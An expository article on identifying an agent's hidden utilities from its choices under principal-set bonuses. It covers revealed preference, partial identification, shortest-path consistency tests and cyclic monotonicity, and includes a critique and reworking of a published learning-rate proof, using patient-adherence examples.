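# Identifying an agent's hidden utilities from its choices when a principal adds bonuses to the options

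## What does a bonus reveal that a plain choice does not?

Inferring utilities from choices means using what someone chooses to work out how much they value each option. An agent picks among several options, and a principal sees the picks but not the agent's valuations. In one version of the problem, the principal can also attach a bonus, usually money, to each option before the agent picks, and can change the bonuses from round to round. By watching which bonuses change the agent's choice, the principal learns how far apart the agent's valuations are.

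Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, give the example of patients who do not take their medicine as prescribed. They cite a World Health Organization figure that this happens about half of the time, and health programmes commonly pay patients to follow their prescriptions more closely. A healthcare provider can often see whether a patient takes the pills, but not how much the side effects and inconvenience bother the patient or how much good the patient thinks the pills do, so it does not know how large a payment is needed.

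Economists have long inferred preferences from purchases, an approach called revealed preference, in which a price works like a negative bonus. Principal-agent theory is the part of economics that studies how one party steers another through payments. *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023) explains that this theory uses the term moral hazard when the agent's actions are hidden, and adverse selection when its preferences or rewards are. For example, an employer faces moral hazard if it cannot observe effort, and adverse selection if it cannot tell how productive a worker is. The bonus problem is a case of adverse selection, since the principal sees every action but none of the values behind it. A closely related problem in computer science is inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer a person's goals from their actions.

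### The basic model

The agent chooses among n options. It values option i at u_i, a fixed number that only the agent knows, and the list u = (u_1, …, u_n) is its utility vector. In each round, or offer, the principal announces a bonus b_i for every option, possibly zero. The agent then takes the option with the largest total, u_i + b_i. The principal sees which option the agent chose but not how close the runner-up came.

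This is the model of Dogan and colleagues, in which u_i is the average reward the agent expects from option i. Outcomes can be uncertain, as long as the agent knows the averages. The model still makes the strong assumptions that the agent never chooses by mistake, that its utilities don't change between offers, and that a bonus of 1 is worth exactly 1 to it.

If the principal offers no bonuses, the agent picks its favourite option every round, so the principal learns nothing after the first round, not even how the agent ranks the other options. The principal could find the full ranking by removing the favourite from the menu, seeing what the agent picks next, and repeating. But the ranking would not show how far apart the utilities are. For example, an agent with utilities (0, 4, 3) and an agent with utilities (0, 400, 1) make the same choice from every menu.

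Now let the principal add bonuses, and suppose the agent takes option i. For every other option j, the total for i must have been at least as large:

u_i + b_i ≥ u_j + b_j

Moving the bonuses to one side gives

u_i − u_j ≥ b_j − b_i

The right-hand side contains only amounts that the principal set, so a single choice gives a lower bound on the difference between two utilities, in the units of the bonus, such as dollars. With no bonuses, the right-hand side is zero, and the choice reveals only that i is at least as good as j.

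How much the principal learns depends on whether the agent took the option with the larger bonus. If the agent takes i even though j carries a larger bonus, it prefers i by at least the difference between the bonuses. If it takes the option with the larger bonus, the principal learns only a limit on how much better the other option could be. For example, suppose three options have utilities (0, 4, 3) and bonuses (2, 0, 3). The totals are 2, 4 and 6, so the agent takes option 3. The principal can conclude that option 2 is worth at most 3 more than option 3 (it is in fact worth 1 more) and that option 1 is worth at most 1 more than option 3 (it is in fact worth 3 less). This choice doesn't show the principal how options 1 and 2 compare with each other.

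### The threshold bonus

Several bonus offers can narrow down the difference between the utilities of two options, u_1 and u_2. Suppose a patient can keep taking about a quarter of the prescribed doses (option 1) or take a little over half (option 2). The provider pays nothing for option 1. It offers 0.3 dollars a week for option 2 and the patient refuses, so u_1 ≥ u_2 + 0.3. The next week it offers 0.5 dollars and the patient accepts, so u_2 + 0.5 ≥ u_1. The difference u_1 − u_2 is therefore between 0.3 and 0.5, inclusive.

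That gap is also the threshold bonus of option 2, the smallest bonus on this option alone that makes the agent take it. Without payments the provider would have known only that the patient prefers option 1. Two offers have turned this into an interval 20 cents wide, and a third offer, at 0.4, would halve the interval whichever way the patient answered. (At the exact threshold the two totals tie and the agent may go either way, which is why the inequalities allow for equality.)

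With more than two options, a bonus on option j has to make it better than the best of the others. If every other bonus is zero, the threshold bonus for j is the highest utility on the menu minus u_j, so the favourite has a threshold of zero. Dogan and colleagues give plausible numbers from a computer simulation of weekly payments for taking statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs. The simulated patients choose among four levels of adherence, with midpoints at 5, 25, 60 and 90 per cent. A patient's utility in dollars a week is kδ − 4.07δ², where δ is the level of adherence, k is the benefit the patient expects from the drug, and the second term is the burden of treatment. k varies widely among patients and averages about 2.08.

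For a patient at that average, the formula gives utilities of 0.094, 0.266, −0.217 and −1.424. Without a bonus, this patient chooses the 25 per cent level. The threshold bonus is 0.483 dollars a week for the 60 per cent level and 1.690 for the 90 per cent level. This could be the patient who refused a bonus of 0.3 and accepted one of 0.5.

A principal that pays bonuses out of its own pocket needs to know the sizes of the agent's utility differences, because they determine how much it costs to change the agent's choice. Dogan and colleagues give an example with four options, which the agent values at (0, 4, 3, 6) and which bring the principal (1, 8, 7, 2). Without bonuses, the agent takes option 4 and the principal gets 2. Moving the agent to option 2 costs just above 2 and leaves the principal with almost 6, while moving it to option 3 costs just above 3 and leaves almost 4, so the principal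 does best to pay for option 2. If the agent's utility for option 4 were 16 instead of 6, the ranking would be the same, but moving the agent to option 2 would cost just above 12 and bring the principal only 8. The principal would then do better to pay nothing and accept 2. A principal that knew only the ranking could not distinguish these two cases, so it would not know whether to offer a bonus.

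### The constant that no bonus removes

Bonuses cannot reveal the absolute level of the agent's utilities. Adding the same number c to every utility raises each total u_i + b_i by c, so the largest total remains the largest. An agent with utilities (0, 4, 3) will therefore respond to any bonuses exactly as an agent with utilities (10, 14, 13) would. TFResource's *Utility-based Choice Theory*, a guide for people who model travel demand, makes the general point that utility has no absolute zero, so only differences count.

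The usual remedy is to measure every utility relative to a reference option. Dogan and colleagues subtract the first option's utility from all of them, which gives the normalised vector (0, u_2 − u_1, …, u_n − u_1) and reduces the number of unknowns from n to n − 1. Both agents above then have the normalised utilities (0, 4, 3). For the average statin patient, with the lowest level of adherence as option 1, the normalised utilities are 0, 0.172, −0.311 and −1.518. In the two-option case, the normalised utility of option 2 lies between −0.5 and −0.3.

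The normalisation loses no information that a principal needs to predict or steer choices within the menu. It does matter if the principal wants to know how well off the agent is, or whether one patient suffers more under treatment than another. The principal cannot learn such things from choices under bonuses unless the reference option has a meaning of its own, as it would if option 1 meant leaving the arrangement.

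Plain choices also leave the scale of the utilities ambiguous, and here a bonus does help. Doubling every utility, from (0, 4, 3) to (0, 8, 6), changes no choice made without bonuses. But if option 1 carries a bonus of 5 and the others carry none, an agent with the original utilities takes option 1, since 5 is more than 4, while an agent with the doubled utilities stays with option 2. The bonus is a known amount in known units, so the utilities can be measured against it, provided the agent values the bonus at its face amount.

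### Identification and estimation

The principal can shrink the 20-cent interval by making more offers, but no number of offers will reveal the additive constant.

The distinction between identification and estimation is standard in econometrics. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference into two steps. An analyst first infers the probability distribution that produced the observations, and then uses that distribution to infer the behaviour of the people behind it. Koopmans called the second step the identification problem. To study it, one assumes the distribution is known exactly, as if data were unlimited, and asks what would remain unknown. Estimation deals with the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of observations. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, concludes that solving an identification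 problem requires stronger assumptions or data of a different kind, because more data of the same kind cannot solve it.

With bonuses, the principal can look for the point at which the agent switches from its favourite option to another. The bonus needed to cause the switch equals the gap between the two options' utilities. Plain choices, however many the principal observes, identify only the favourite. They narrow the other utilities to a range (each is no higher than the favourite's), which econometricians call partial identification.

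Even with unlimited repetition, what the principal can learn depends on which bonuses it offers. A provider that only ever alternates between 0.3 and 0.5 can learn that the gap lies between those values, but no more, so the gap is only partially identified. Adding an offer of 0.4 would narrow that interval, while repeating the old offers would not. Identification requires that any two different normalised utility vectors lead to different choices under some of the principal's offers. Dogan and colleagues prove that bonuses drawn at random from a wide enough interval meet this condition.

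Inverse reinforcement learning ran into the identification problem early. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) tried to infer a reward function, the counterpart of the utility vector, from the behaviour of someone who acts optimally over a sequence of steps. They found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, which they called degeneracy. A set of reading notes on their paper, titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, records that a reward of zero everywhere is always among the solutions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that if nothing is worth anything, every course of action is equally good, so whatever the observed person did counts as optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the difficulty back to Russell in 1998 and stress that it persists even with perfect information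 about optimal behaviour, so it is an identification problem.

Ng and Russell responded with a heuristic of choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed behaviour stand out as far as possible from the alternatives. This adds a stronger assumption, which is one of Manski's two remedies. A bonus provides the other, new data. An agent with zero utility for everything would always take the option with the largest bonus, so the patient's single refusal of 0.3 dollars is enough to rule out the all-zero vector.

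The zero-reward example also does not apply to every model. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the example has left the wrong impression that rewards can never be identified from behaviour. In some models, a constant reward does not explain every behaviour. One is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent spreads its choices over good and less good actions. The basic model has no such spread, so the additional information has to come from the bonuses.

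Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to behaviour over many steps. They assume that a person maximises the sum of a hidden reward, which stays the same across tasks, and a known reward specific to each task. (They call the learning program the agent, so the person here corresponds to the agent in the basic model.) In one of their examples, a person is driving, the hidden reward covers things like courtesy to pedestrians, and the known reward might be for completing a parallel park. They note that observing a single task cannot identify the hidden reward, because infinitely many rewards would have produced the same behaviour. Observing all possible tasks reduces the ambiguity to an additive constant, which they remove by setting the reward of a chosen reference state to zero.

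## Which utilities remain possible after a series of offers?

Each choice rules out some of the utilities that the agent might have, and the principal can combine these exclusions over many offers. Let s be the normalised utilities, with s_1 = 0. If the agent takes option i under the bonuses b_1, …, b_n, then for every other option a

s_a − s_i ≤ b_i − b_a

This is the earlier inequality for a single choice, rearranged to give an upper bound on how much better the rejected option a can be than the chosen one. Each offer yields n − 1 such bounds. The consistent set contains every vector s that satisfies all the bounds collected so far. Each bound removes everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the set is a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a polygon or cube.

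For each ordered pair of options (i, a), the principal needs to store only the smallest value of b_i − b_a among the offers in which the agent took i. Suppose the agent took option 1 three times, when its bonus exceeded that of option 2 by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The choice at 0.5 gives s_2 ≤ 0.5, which already implies the bounds on s_2 from the other two choices. With n options there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so a principal with ten options stores at most 90 numbers, however many offers it has made.

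*Tropical Geometry and Mechanism Design* (Crowell and Tran, 2016) gives the same count for a problem of the same form. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that devises rules and prices for people with private information. The designer considers how much each possible type of person would value each outcome and looks for prices at which every type picks the outcome intended for it. A price here works like a negative utility, and the types' values work like bonuses. The prices that succeed form a polytope with one bounding plane for each ordered pair of outcomes. It can have far more corners than planes, with up to 6 corners for three outcomes and, by the formula that Crowell and Tran cite, up to 48,620 for ten. Listing the bounds can therefore describe the set much more briefly than listing the corners.

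### An example with three offers

Let the true normalised utilities be (0, 0.4, −0.2), which the principal does not know. It makes three offers.

| Offer | Bonuses | Totals | Choice | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0, 0.9) | 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 | option 3 | s_3 ≥ −0.4 and s_2 − s_3 ≤ 0.9 |
| B | (0.3, 0, 0.2) | 0.3, 0.4, 0.0 | option 2 | s_2 ≥ 0.3 and s_3 − s_2 ≤ −0.2 |
| C | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5, 0.4, −0.2 | option 1 | s_2 ≤ 0.5 and s_3 ≤ 0.5 |

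Offers B and C together put s_2 between 0.3 and 0.5, and offer A gives s_3 ≥ −0.4. Offer C alone limits s_3 to at most 0.5, but combining offers B and C gives a tighter bound that no single choice implies. The agent's choice in offer B means that option 3 is at least 0.2 worse than option 2, and s_2 is at most 0.5, so s_3 is at most 0.3.

In the (s_2, s_3) plane, the consistent set is a quadrilateral with corners at (0.3, −0.4), (0.5, −0.4), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1). The true point, (0.4, −0.2), lies inside it. Two of the six bounds, s_3 ≤ 0.5 and s_2 − s_3 ≤ 0.9, are redundant because the other four imply them.

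The separate ranges for s_2 and s_3 do not fully describe this figure. The vector (0, 0.3, 0.3) lies within both ranges, but an agent with those utilities would have taken option 3 in offer B. Crowell and Tran give a similar example, in which a vector of prices lies between the extremes for every outcome but fails to steer people as intended. A principal that records only a range for each option therefore keeps some vectors that the agent's choices have already ruled out.

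### Picking an estimate from the set

Dogan and colleagues take any point of the consistent set as their estimate. They find it with a linear program, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The constraints here are the bounds from the agent's choices and s_1 = 0. The expression to minimise is the constant 0, so all points that satisfy the constraints are equally good solutions.

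The estimator can also be written as a loss function that adds zero for each choice a candidate vector explains and infinity for each choice it does not. A vector that narrowly fails to explain one choice in a thousand therefore has the same infinite loss as one that explains none, so a single mistake by the agent can rule out the true utilities.

The program also requires every s_a to lie between −D and D, where D is the largest gap that the principal thinks possible. Without this limit, the set can extend indefinitely. If the agent has never taken option 3, its choices put no lower bound on s_3, because the agent would also have passed over a worse option 3. Once the agent has taken every option at least once, its choices alone bound every difference. Dogan and colleagues' payment policy ensures this by first placing the maximum bonus on each option in turn, although they include these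 offers so that the principal can observe its own reward from each option.

While the set is large, two valid estimates can lead to very different payments. After offers A, B and C, the program might return (0, 0.5, 0.3) or (0, 0.3, −0.4). Option 2 is the favourite under every vector in the set, so the threshold bonus for option 3 is s_2 − s_3. This is 0.2 under the first estimate and 0.7 under the second, while the true value is 0.6. A principal that relied on the first estimate would offer too little, and the agent would stay with option 2. To be sure of moving the agent to option 3, the principal must offer slightly more than 0.9, the largest value of s_2 − s_3 in the set.

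Dogan and colleagues deal with this by adding an allowance to the estimated threshold. The allowance shrinks as random offers accumulate, since the set then converges to the true vector at a rate they can bound.

### Shortest paths give the tightest bounds

The chained bound on s_3 passed through only one intermediate option. With many options, a useful chain can pass through several, and a graph makes such chains easy to find. The graph has one node for each option, and the length of the arrow from node i to node a is the tightest direct bound on s_a − s_i. Lengths can be negative. In the example, the arrow from 1 to 2 has length 0.5, the arrow from 2 to 3 has length −0.2, and the arrow from 1 to 3 has length 0.5.

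Adding the inequalities along a path cancels the utilities of the options in between:

(s_2 − s_1) + (s_3 − s_2) = s_3 − s_1 ≤ 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3

The length of any path from i to a is therefore an upper bound on s_a − s_i, and the shortest path gives the tightest bound. Paths from a to i give lower bounds. The shortest path from 3 to 1 is the direct arrow of length 0.4, so s_1 − s_3 ≤ 0.4, or equivalently s_3 ≥ −0.4.

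No tighter bounds are possible, because the shortest distances form a vector of utilities that fits the choices. Going through i is one way to reach a, so the shortest distance to a is at most the shortest distance to i plus the length of the arrow from i to a. This is the inequality that a consistent vector must satisfy. In the example, the vector of shortest distances from node 1, (0, 0.5, 0.3), therefore belongs to the set, with both s_2 and s_3 at their upper limits.

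A standard procedure finds the shortest paths between every pair of options. It goes through the options one by one and checks, for each pair, whether a detour through the current option is shorter than the best path found so far. If it is, the detour's length replaces the old bound. The number of comparisons grows with the cube of the number of options, so ten options require about a thousand. After a new offer, the principal updates the direct bounds for the option that the agent took and runs the procedure again.

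The length of the shortest round trip between two options is the width of the range of possible differences between their utilities. For example, the shortest path from 1 to 3 has length 0.3 and the shortest path back has length 0.4, so the range for s_3 has width 0.7. If a round trip has length zero, the choices determine the difference exactly.

### Choices that no utilities explain

If a round trip has negative length, no fixed utilities fit the choices. For example, the patient whom the provider pays only for option 2, the higher level of adherence, might accept 0.3 dollars one week but refuse 0.5 dollars the next. The acceptance gives s_1 − s_2 ≤ 0.3, and the refusal gives s_2 − s_1 ≤ −0.5. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.2, which is false. In the graph, the trip from option 1 to option 2 and back has length −0.2.

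The recorded choices are consistent with the basic model exactly when no such cycle exists. *Revealed Preference Test and Shortest Path Problem* (Shiozawa, 2016) states the underlying theorem that three conditions on a graph are equivalent: it has no cycle of negative length, shortest paths exist from a starting node to all the others, and some assignment of numbers to the nodes satisfies every bound. A negative cycle rules out a shortest path because each extra lap makes the path shorter. Without such a cycle, the shortest distances give a vector that explains every choice. The principal can include its limit D in the same test by adding arrows of length D in both directions between option 1 and every other option.

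Equivalently, the choices are consistent if and only if the agent could not have collected more in bonuses, over any group of offers, by taking the same options in a different order. The patient collected 0.3 dollars in total by taking option 2 in the first week and option 1 in the second. The opposite order would have paid 0.5 dollars. The utilities would have added up to the same amount, so an agent that follows the basic model would not have forgone the extra 0.2 dollars.

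Checking offers two at a time can miss contradictions. Suppose an agent takes option 1 under bonuses (0.2, 0.3, 0), option 2 under (0, 0.2, 0.3) and option 3 under (0.3, 0, 0.2). Any two of these choices are consistent with some utility vector, but all three together are not. They imply that option 1 is at least 0.1 better than option 2, option 2 at least 0.1 better than option 3, and option 3 at least 0.1 better than option 1, so the cycle through all three options has length −0.3.

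### Cyclic monotonicity and tests of consumer choice

Economists call this condition cyclic or cyclical monotonicity. Rochet applied it to mechanism design in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). "Quasilinear" means that a person's utility is the value of an option plus money, as in u_i + b_i. *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (Rochet, 2024) restates the result that prices can make each type of person choose the intended outcome if and only if a certain sum is never positive around any cycle of types. Each term is how much more the next type values the current type's outcome than the current type does. In the bonus problem, each offer corresponds to a type, and the sum is the extra bonus the agent could have collected by rearranging its choices.

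If such prices exist, the condition must hold, which is easy to prove by adding up inequalities, as in the patient example. Rochet calls the converse much less obvious and describes it as an extension of a theorem by Rockafellar in convex analysis. He also reports a later result by Saks and Yu, who showed in 2005 that, with finitely many outcomes, checking pairs is enough if the types fill a convex region. For the bonus problem, this means that checking pairs is enough if the principal knows what the agent would choose under every bonus vector in a solid region, such as a box. A finite list of offers does not provide that, so the principal has to check longer cycles too.

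Brown and Calsamiglia developed the corresponding test for shoppers in *The Nonparametric Approach to Applied Welfare Analysis* (2005; journal publication 2007), which gives necessary and sufficient conditions for quasilinear utility to explain a consumer's purchases. In Shiozawa's presentation of the test, each node of a graph is an observed purchase of a bundle of goods. The length of the arrow from one purchase to another is how much more the second bundle costs than the first at the first purchase's prices. The purchases pass if the graph has no negative cycle.

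The older and more widely used test, from Afriat's theorem of 1967, checks whether any increasing utility function could explain the purchases, without requiring money to have a constant value. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains that purchases fail the test if they contain a cycle in which the consumer repeatedly passes over a bundle that costs no more than the one bought, and at least once passes over one that costs less. *The Strong Law of Demand* (Brown and Calsamiglia) shows that quasilinear utility corresponds to the special case of Afriat's inequalities in which an extra unit of income is worth the same at every purchase.

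Without that assumption, the choices of the patient who accepted 0.3 and refused 0.5 can be consistent. If a dollar was worth half as much to the patient in the week of the refusal, the refusal means only that the gap was at least 0.25, and a gap between 0.25 and 0.3 explains both choices. No utilities can explain the three-option cycle, whatever positive value a dollar had in each offer, because the agent always passed over a larger bonus on the next option in the cycle.

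### Why passing the test does not prove the model

A short record of choices can be consistent by luck. Suppose an agent chooses between two options by coin toss, and the principal offers bonuses of 0.3 and 0.5 on option 2. Of the four possible pairs of answers, the only inconsistent one is accepting 0.3 and refusing 0.5, so the agent is consistent three times out of four. With ten different bonuses, only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers are consistent, one for each place at which the agent could switch from refusing to accepting. The agent would produce one of these about 1 per cent of the time.

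An agent that always takes the same option also passes the test, even if it ignores the bonuses. All the arrows start from a single node, so no cycle can form. The principal would wrongly conclude that the agent strongly prefers this option. The principal can discover the problem only if it has a limit D on the utility gap and offers bonuses that differ by more than D.

In *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences*, Castillo and Freer (2021) tested quasilinear utility in the laboratory. They gave 65 students 20 menus, each with ten contracts that offered a payment for a number of data-entry tasks. Only 11 students' choices fitted quasilinear utility exactly, and all 11 had chosen the same number of tasks from every menu. To allow for mistakes, Castillo and Freer measured the largest share of each student's choices that was consistent with a theory, and compared it with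 the shares for simulated students who chose at random. At the 5 per cent significance level, 50 of the 65 students behaved like maximisers of some utility function, and 43 of those 50 also fitted quasilinear utility. This is fairly strong support for the model, but the payments were below 30 dollars, and Castillo and Freer suggest that the model may hold only for small changes in income.

Even a long and varied record of choices cannot single out the basic model, because other models have the same implications. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that the condition in Brown and Calsamiglia's test also characterises Browning's 1989 model, in which a consumer maximises the sum of utilities over several periods. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) similarly concludes that cyclical monotonicity characterises both quasilinear and additive utility. An agent also passes the test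 if it consistently answers as if it had different utilities, or if it values every dollar twice as much as the model assumes. In both cases the consistent set shrinks toward a vector that predicts the agent's choices but differs from its true utilities.

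## Why do random bonuses identify bounded utilities?

Each new choice can only add bounds, so the set of consistent utility vectors never grows. The bonuses determine whether it shrinks to a single point. If the principal draws them at random from an interval wider than the largest possible utility gap, every vector except the true one will eventually be inconsistent with some choice.

With two options, the agent takes option 2 when b_2 − b_1 is larger than the gap u_1 − u_2, so each choice shows whether the gap is smaller than a random number. Suppose the gap is 0.4 and the principal draws both bonuses uniformly between 0 and 3. If the bonus difference falls between 0.4 and 0.5, the principal can rule out a gap of 0.5, because the agent takes option 2 and an agent with a gap of 0.5 would take option 1. This happens in about 3 per cent of offers, so a couple of hundred offers will probably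 be enough to rule out 0.5.

With more than two options, the agent may choose a third, and that choice doesn't reveal how the first two compare. A proof has to show that the agent chooses one of the first two often enough to compare them.

### The published theorem

Dogan and colleagues give such a proof for the basic model in a 2023 paper that they have since revised. They assume that the agent never errs and that its utilities lie in a known interval of length D, with D at least 1. The principal draws each bonus independently and uniformly from an interval that has the same lower end but extends past the upper end by a margin m, which is positive and at most D − 1. The bonus range is therefore W = D + m.

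The proof starts with one random offer and one wrong utility vector. The offer refutes the vector if the agent takes an option that the vector does not rank first. Let β be the vector's distance from the truth, meaning its largest error in any normalised utility. Each of three propositions gives a lower bound on the probability of refutation for a different kind of wrong vector.

Proposition 1 covers vectors that have no favourite in common with the agent. Suppose the bonuses on the agent's favourite and on the vector's favourite are both high, and all the others are low. If the vector's favourite carries the larger bonus, but by less than the true gap g between the two options, the agent still takes its own favourite and so refutes the vector. The bonus difference falls in this interval with probability

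1/2 − (W − g)²/(2W²)

and the full bound multiplies this by the probabilities that the two bonuses are high and the others low.

Propositions 2 and 3 deal with vectors that do share a favourite with the agent. In Proposition 2 the largest error concerns some other option, and in Proposition 3 it concerns the shared favourite itself. Both proofs compare the option with the largest error to option 1, whose utility is zero in every normalised vector. The vector misjudges the difference between these two options by β, so for some bonus differences it predicts the wrong one. The bonuses on both must also be high enough to lift them above the favourite. For Proposition 2 the resulting bound is

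(β²/W²) · (1 − (m + ω)/W)² · (m/W)^(n−2)

where ω is the largest absolute value of any entry in the true vector or in the wrong vectors close to the one under study. Proposition 3 has nearly the same bound.

Proposition 4 combines the three cases. For some positive constant α, one random offer refutes any vector at distance β or more with probability at least αβ². This identifies the agent's utilities, because no wrong vector can match the agent's choices under all random offers.

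Theorem 1 extends the result to N random offers. Its proof covers the set of wrong vectors with small boxes and adds up the probabilities that a vector in each box survives. Corollary 1 applies the sum to the estimator, which always picks a vector that has survived. In the form that the proof reaches, the bound is

P(error > β) ≤ exp(−α(N − 1)β² − n log β + n log 2D)

The first term in the exponent shrinks the probability as the number of offers grows, and the other two account for the number of boxes. The last step of the proof replaces 2D + 1 with 2D, which affects the constant but not the rate. Solving for β shows that the error falls roughly like √(log N / N).

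### Where the published proof falls short

Proposition 4 requires a single positive α that works for every wrong vector. Examples with two options show that the previous three propositions do not guarantee that such an α exists. Let D = 2 and m = 1, so W = 3.

| True utilities | Wrong vector | Bound from the published proof | Actual probability of refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.01) | (0, −1) | below 0.004 | 0.28 |
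| (0, −1) | (0, −2) | 0 | 0.17 |
| (0, −1) | (0, −1.5) | none | 0.10 |

In the first row the agent barely prefers option 2, and the wrong vector strongly favours option 1. The bound in Proposition 1 depends on the true gap g between the two favourites, which is only 0.01 here. If g were 0.001, the bound would fall to about a tenth of its value, although the actual probability would hardly change. The proof counts only the offers in which the vector's favourite carries the larger bonus, but nearly all of the 28 per cent comes from offers in which the agent's favourite carries a slightly larger bonus.

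For any given agent the smallest relevant gap is positive, so α would still be positive if this were the only weakness. But α would then depend on the utilities that the principal is trying to learn. That is a practical problem because the payment policy of Dogan and colleagues uses α to compute how much to add to the estimated threshold bonus.

The second row shows a more serious problem. Since W = D + m, the factor 1 − (m + ω)/W in Propositions 2 and 3 equals (D − ω)/W. This is zero when any entry lies at the edge of the allowed set, as −2 does here. Vectors with such entries are still candidates, so the smallest bound over all candidates is zero and no positive α follows.

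The third row shows that the proof wrongly assumes independence. Refuting (0, −1.5) requires option 2's bonus to exceed option 1's by between 1 and 1.5. The proof also requires both bonuses to lie in the top 0.5 of the range, so they can differ by at most 0.5. The two conditions cannot hold together, yet the proof multiplies their probabilities. Although the proof fails, the inequality in Proposition 2 still holds in this example, because its lower bound on the probability is only about 0.0008.

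The proof of Theorem 1 also has a gap. It selects the vector in each box that best fits the observed choices, then applies a bound that holds only for a vector fixed before the choices were made, which is less likely to survive than one selected for its fit.

These are faults in the argument and do not make the conclusion false. A different choice of offers avoids all of them.

### A direct proof

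The following proof is original and does not appear in the literature cited here. It uses the assumptions of Dogan and colleagues, except that D can be any positive number and m has no upper limit.

Let u be the true utility vector and v a rival, and let no two entries within either vector differ by more than D. Compute v − u, the rival's error for each option. Let i be the option with the largest entry of v − u, j the option with the smallest, and ρ the difference between those two entries. If ρ is zero, the vectors differ only by a constant, so they are the same after normalisation. Otherwise v overstates the value of i relative to j by ρ:

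v_i − v_j = u_i − u_j + ρ

The agent prefers j to i when b_i − b_j is less than u_j − u_i. An agent with utilities v would prefer i to j when b_i − b_j is more than v_j − v_i, which equals u_j − u_i − ρ. The two agents therefore disagree about i and j whenever

u_j − u_i − ρ < b_i − b_j < u_j − u_i

This interval has length ρ. Both of its ends lie between −D and D, because each is a difference between two entries of u or of v.

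We also need to ensure that the agent chooses either i or j. If the interval contains zero, we keep only the longer of the two parts on either side of zero. What remains has length at least ρ/2, and throughout it the same option, either i or j, has the larger bonus. We consider offers in which this larger bonus is within m/2 of the top of the range and the bonus on every option other than i and j is within m/2 of the bottom. The smaller of b_i and b_j still fits in the range, because it is at most D below the larger one and so at least m/2 above the bottom.

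In such an offer, whichever of i and j has the larger bonus has a bonus at least W − m = D larger than that of every option other than i and j. No two options' utilities differ by more than D, so the agent ranks it above those options. If it is j, the agent takes j, since it also prefers j to i. If it is i, the agent ranks j above i and i above the rest, so it again takes j. An agent with utilities v would have preferred i to j, so the choice rules out v.

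The larger bonus falls within m/2 of the top with probability m/(2W), and each of the n − 2 remaining bonuses falls within m/2 of the bottom with the same probability. Given the larger bonus, the smaller one must land in an interval of length at least ρ/2, which has probability at least ρ/(2W). The draws are independent, so one offer refutes v with probability at least

(ρ/2W) · (m/2W)^(n−1)

This is positive for every rival, including those at the edge of the allowed set, and the constant depends only on numbers the principal knows. For the three rows of the table, it gives 0.028, 0.028 and 0.014.

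In an example with three options, the agent has utilities (0, 0.4, −0.2), the rival vector is (0, 0.3, 0.3), and again D = 2 and W = 3. The rival's errors are 0, −0.1 and 0.5, so i is option 3, j is option 2 and ρ is 0.6. The two vectors imply different choices between these two options when the bonus on option 3 exceeds the bonus on option 2 by less than 0.6. With bonuses (0.2, 2.4, 2.8), the agent's totals are 0.2, 2.8 and 2.6, so it takes option 2. The rival's totals are 0.2, 2.7 and 3.1, so an agent with those utilities would take option 3.

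The formula shows that at least 0.28 per cent of random offers refute this rival. The exact probability is about 18 per cent, more than sixty times as much. The bound is low because the proof counts only offers of one convenient form, while many others also separate the two vectors. It is enough to establish identification and the rate of learning, but too loose to predict how many offers the principal will need.

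### How fast the error falls

An offer of this kind can rule out more than one rival utility vector. Suppose the agent takes j when b_i − b_j is less than ε below u_j − u_i. The choice then implies that the utility of i exceeds that of j by less than u_i − u_j + ε, which rules out every vector that overstates u_i − u_j by ε or more.

The principal therefore needs only one suitable offer for each ordered pair of options, and there are n(n − 1) of these. The previous argument, with ε in place of ρ, shows that an offer is suitable for a given pair with probability at least

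p = (ε/2W) · (m/2W)^(n−1)

(For some pairs, overstating the difference by ε would take it past D. The limit D already excludes those vectors, so such pairs need no offer.) The probability that N offers include none suitable for a given pair is at most (1 − p)^N. Adding up over the pairs gives

P(some consistent vector has ρ > ε) ≤ n² · exp(−pN)

The bound covers the whole consistent set at once, so it holds for any rule that picks an estimate from the set, even one that looks at the data first. It also needs no boxes. To leave a failure probability of at most δ, it is enough that

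ε = (2W/N) · (2W/m)^(n−1) · log(n²/δ)

The distance β used by Dogan and colleagues is never larger than ρ, because option 1 has no error in a normalised vector. Therefore β is also at most ε.

For a fixed number of options and a fixed δ, the error falls like 1/N, while the published bound falls like √(log N / N). Increasing the number of offers N from 100 to 1,000 divides the first rate by ten but the second by only about 2.6.

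The slower rate comes from a step in the published proofs of Propositions 2 and 3. The probability that a bonus difference lands in an interval of length β is roughly proportional to β as long as the interval stays away from the extreme differences −W and W, which the margin guarantees. But the proofs replace the term proportional to β with a smaller one proportional to β². When β is 0.01, the replacement can be a hundred times smaller.

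The 1/N rate is faster than the 1/√N rate at which averages of noisy measurements usually improve. This is because the principal looks for the closest bonus differences on either side of a sharp threshold instead of averaging, and the spacing between N random points shrinks like 1/N. In the example with a gap of 0.4 and bonuses between 0 and 3, the interval left for the gap is on average about 0.07 wide after 100 offers and 0.007 after 1,000.

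Learning theory has a similar contrast. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) considers a program that learns a flat boundary between two classes from N labelled points. If each label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, the share of points on which the learned and true boundaries disagree falls like 1/N, up to a logarithmic factor. If the labels follow no such rule, only the standard guarantee of about 1/√N for the excess error remains. When each offer is treated as a point and the agent's choice as its label, an agent that never errs corresponds to a labelling error of zero.

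### Bonuses narrower than the gap

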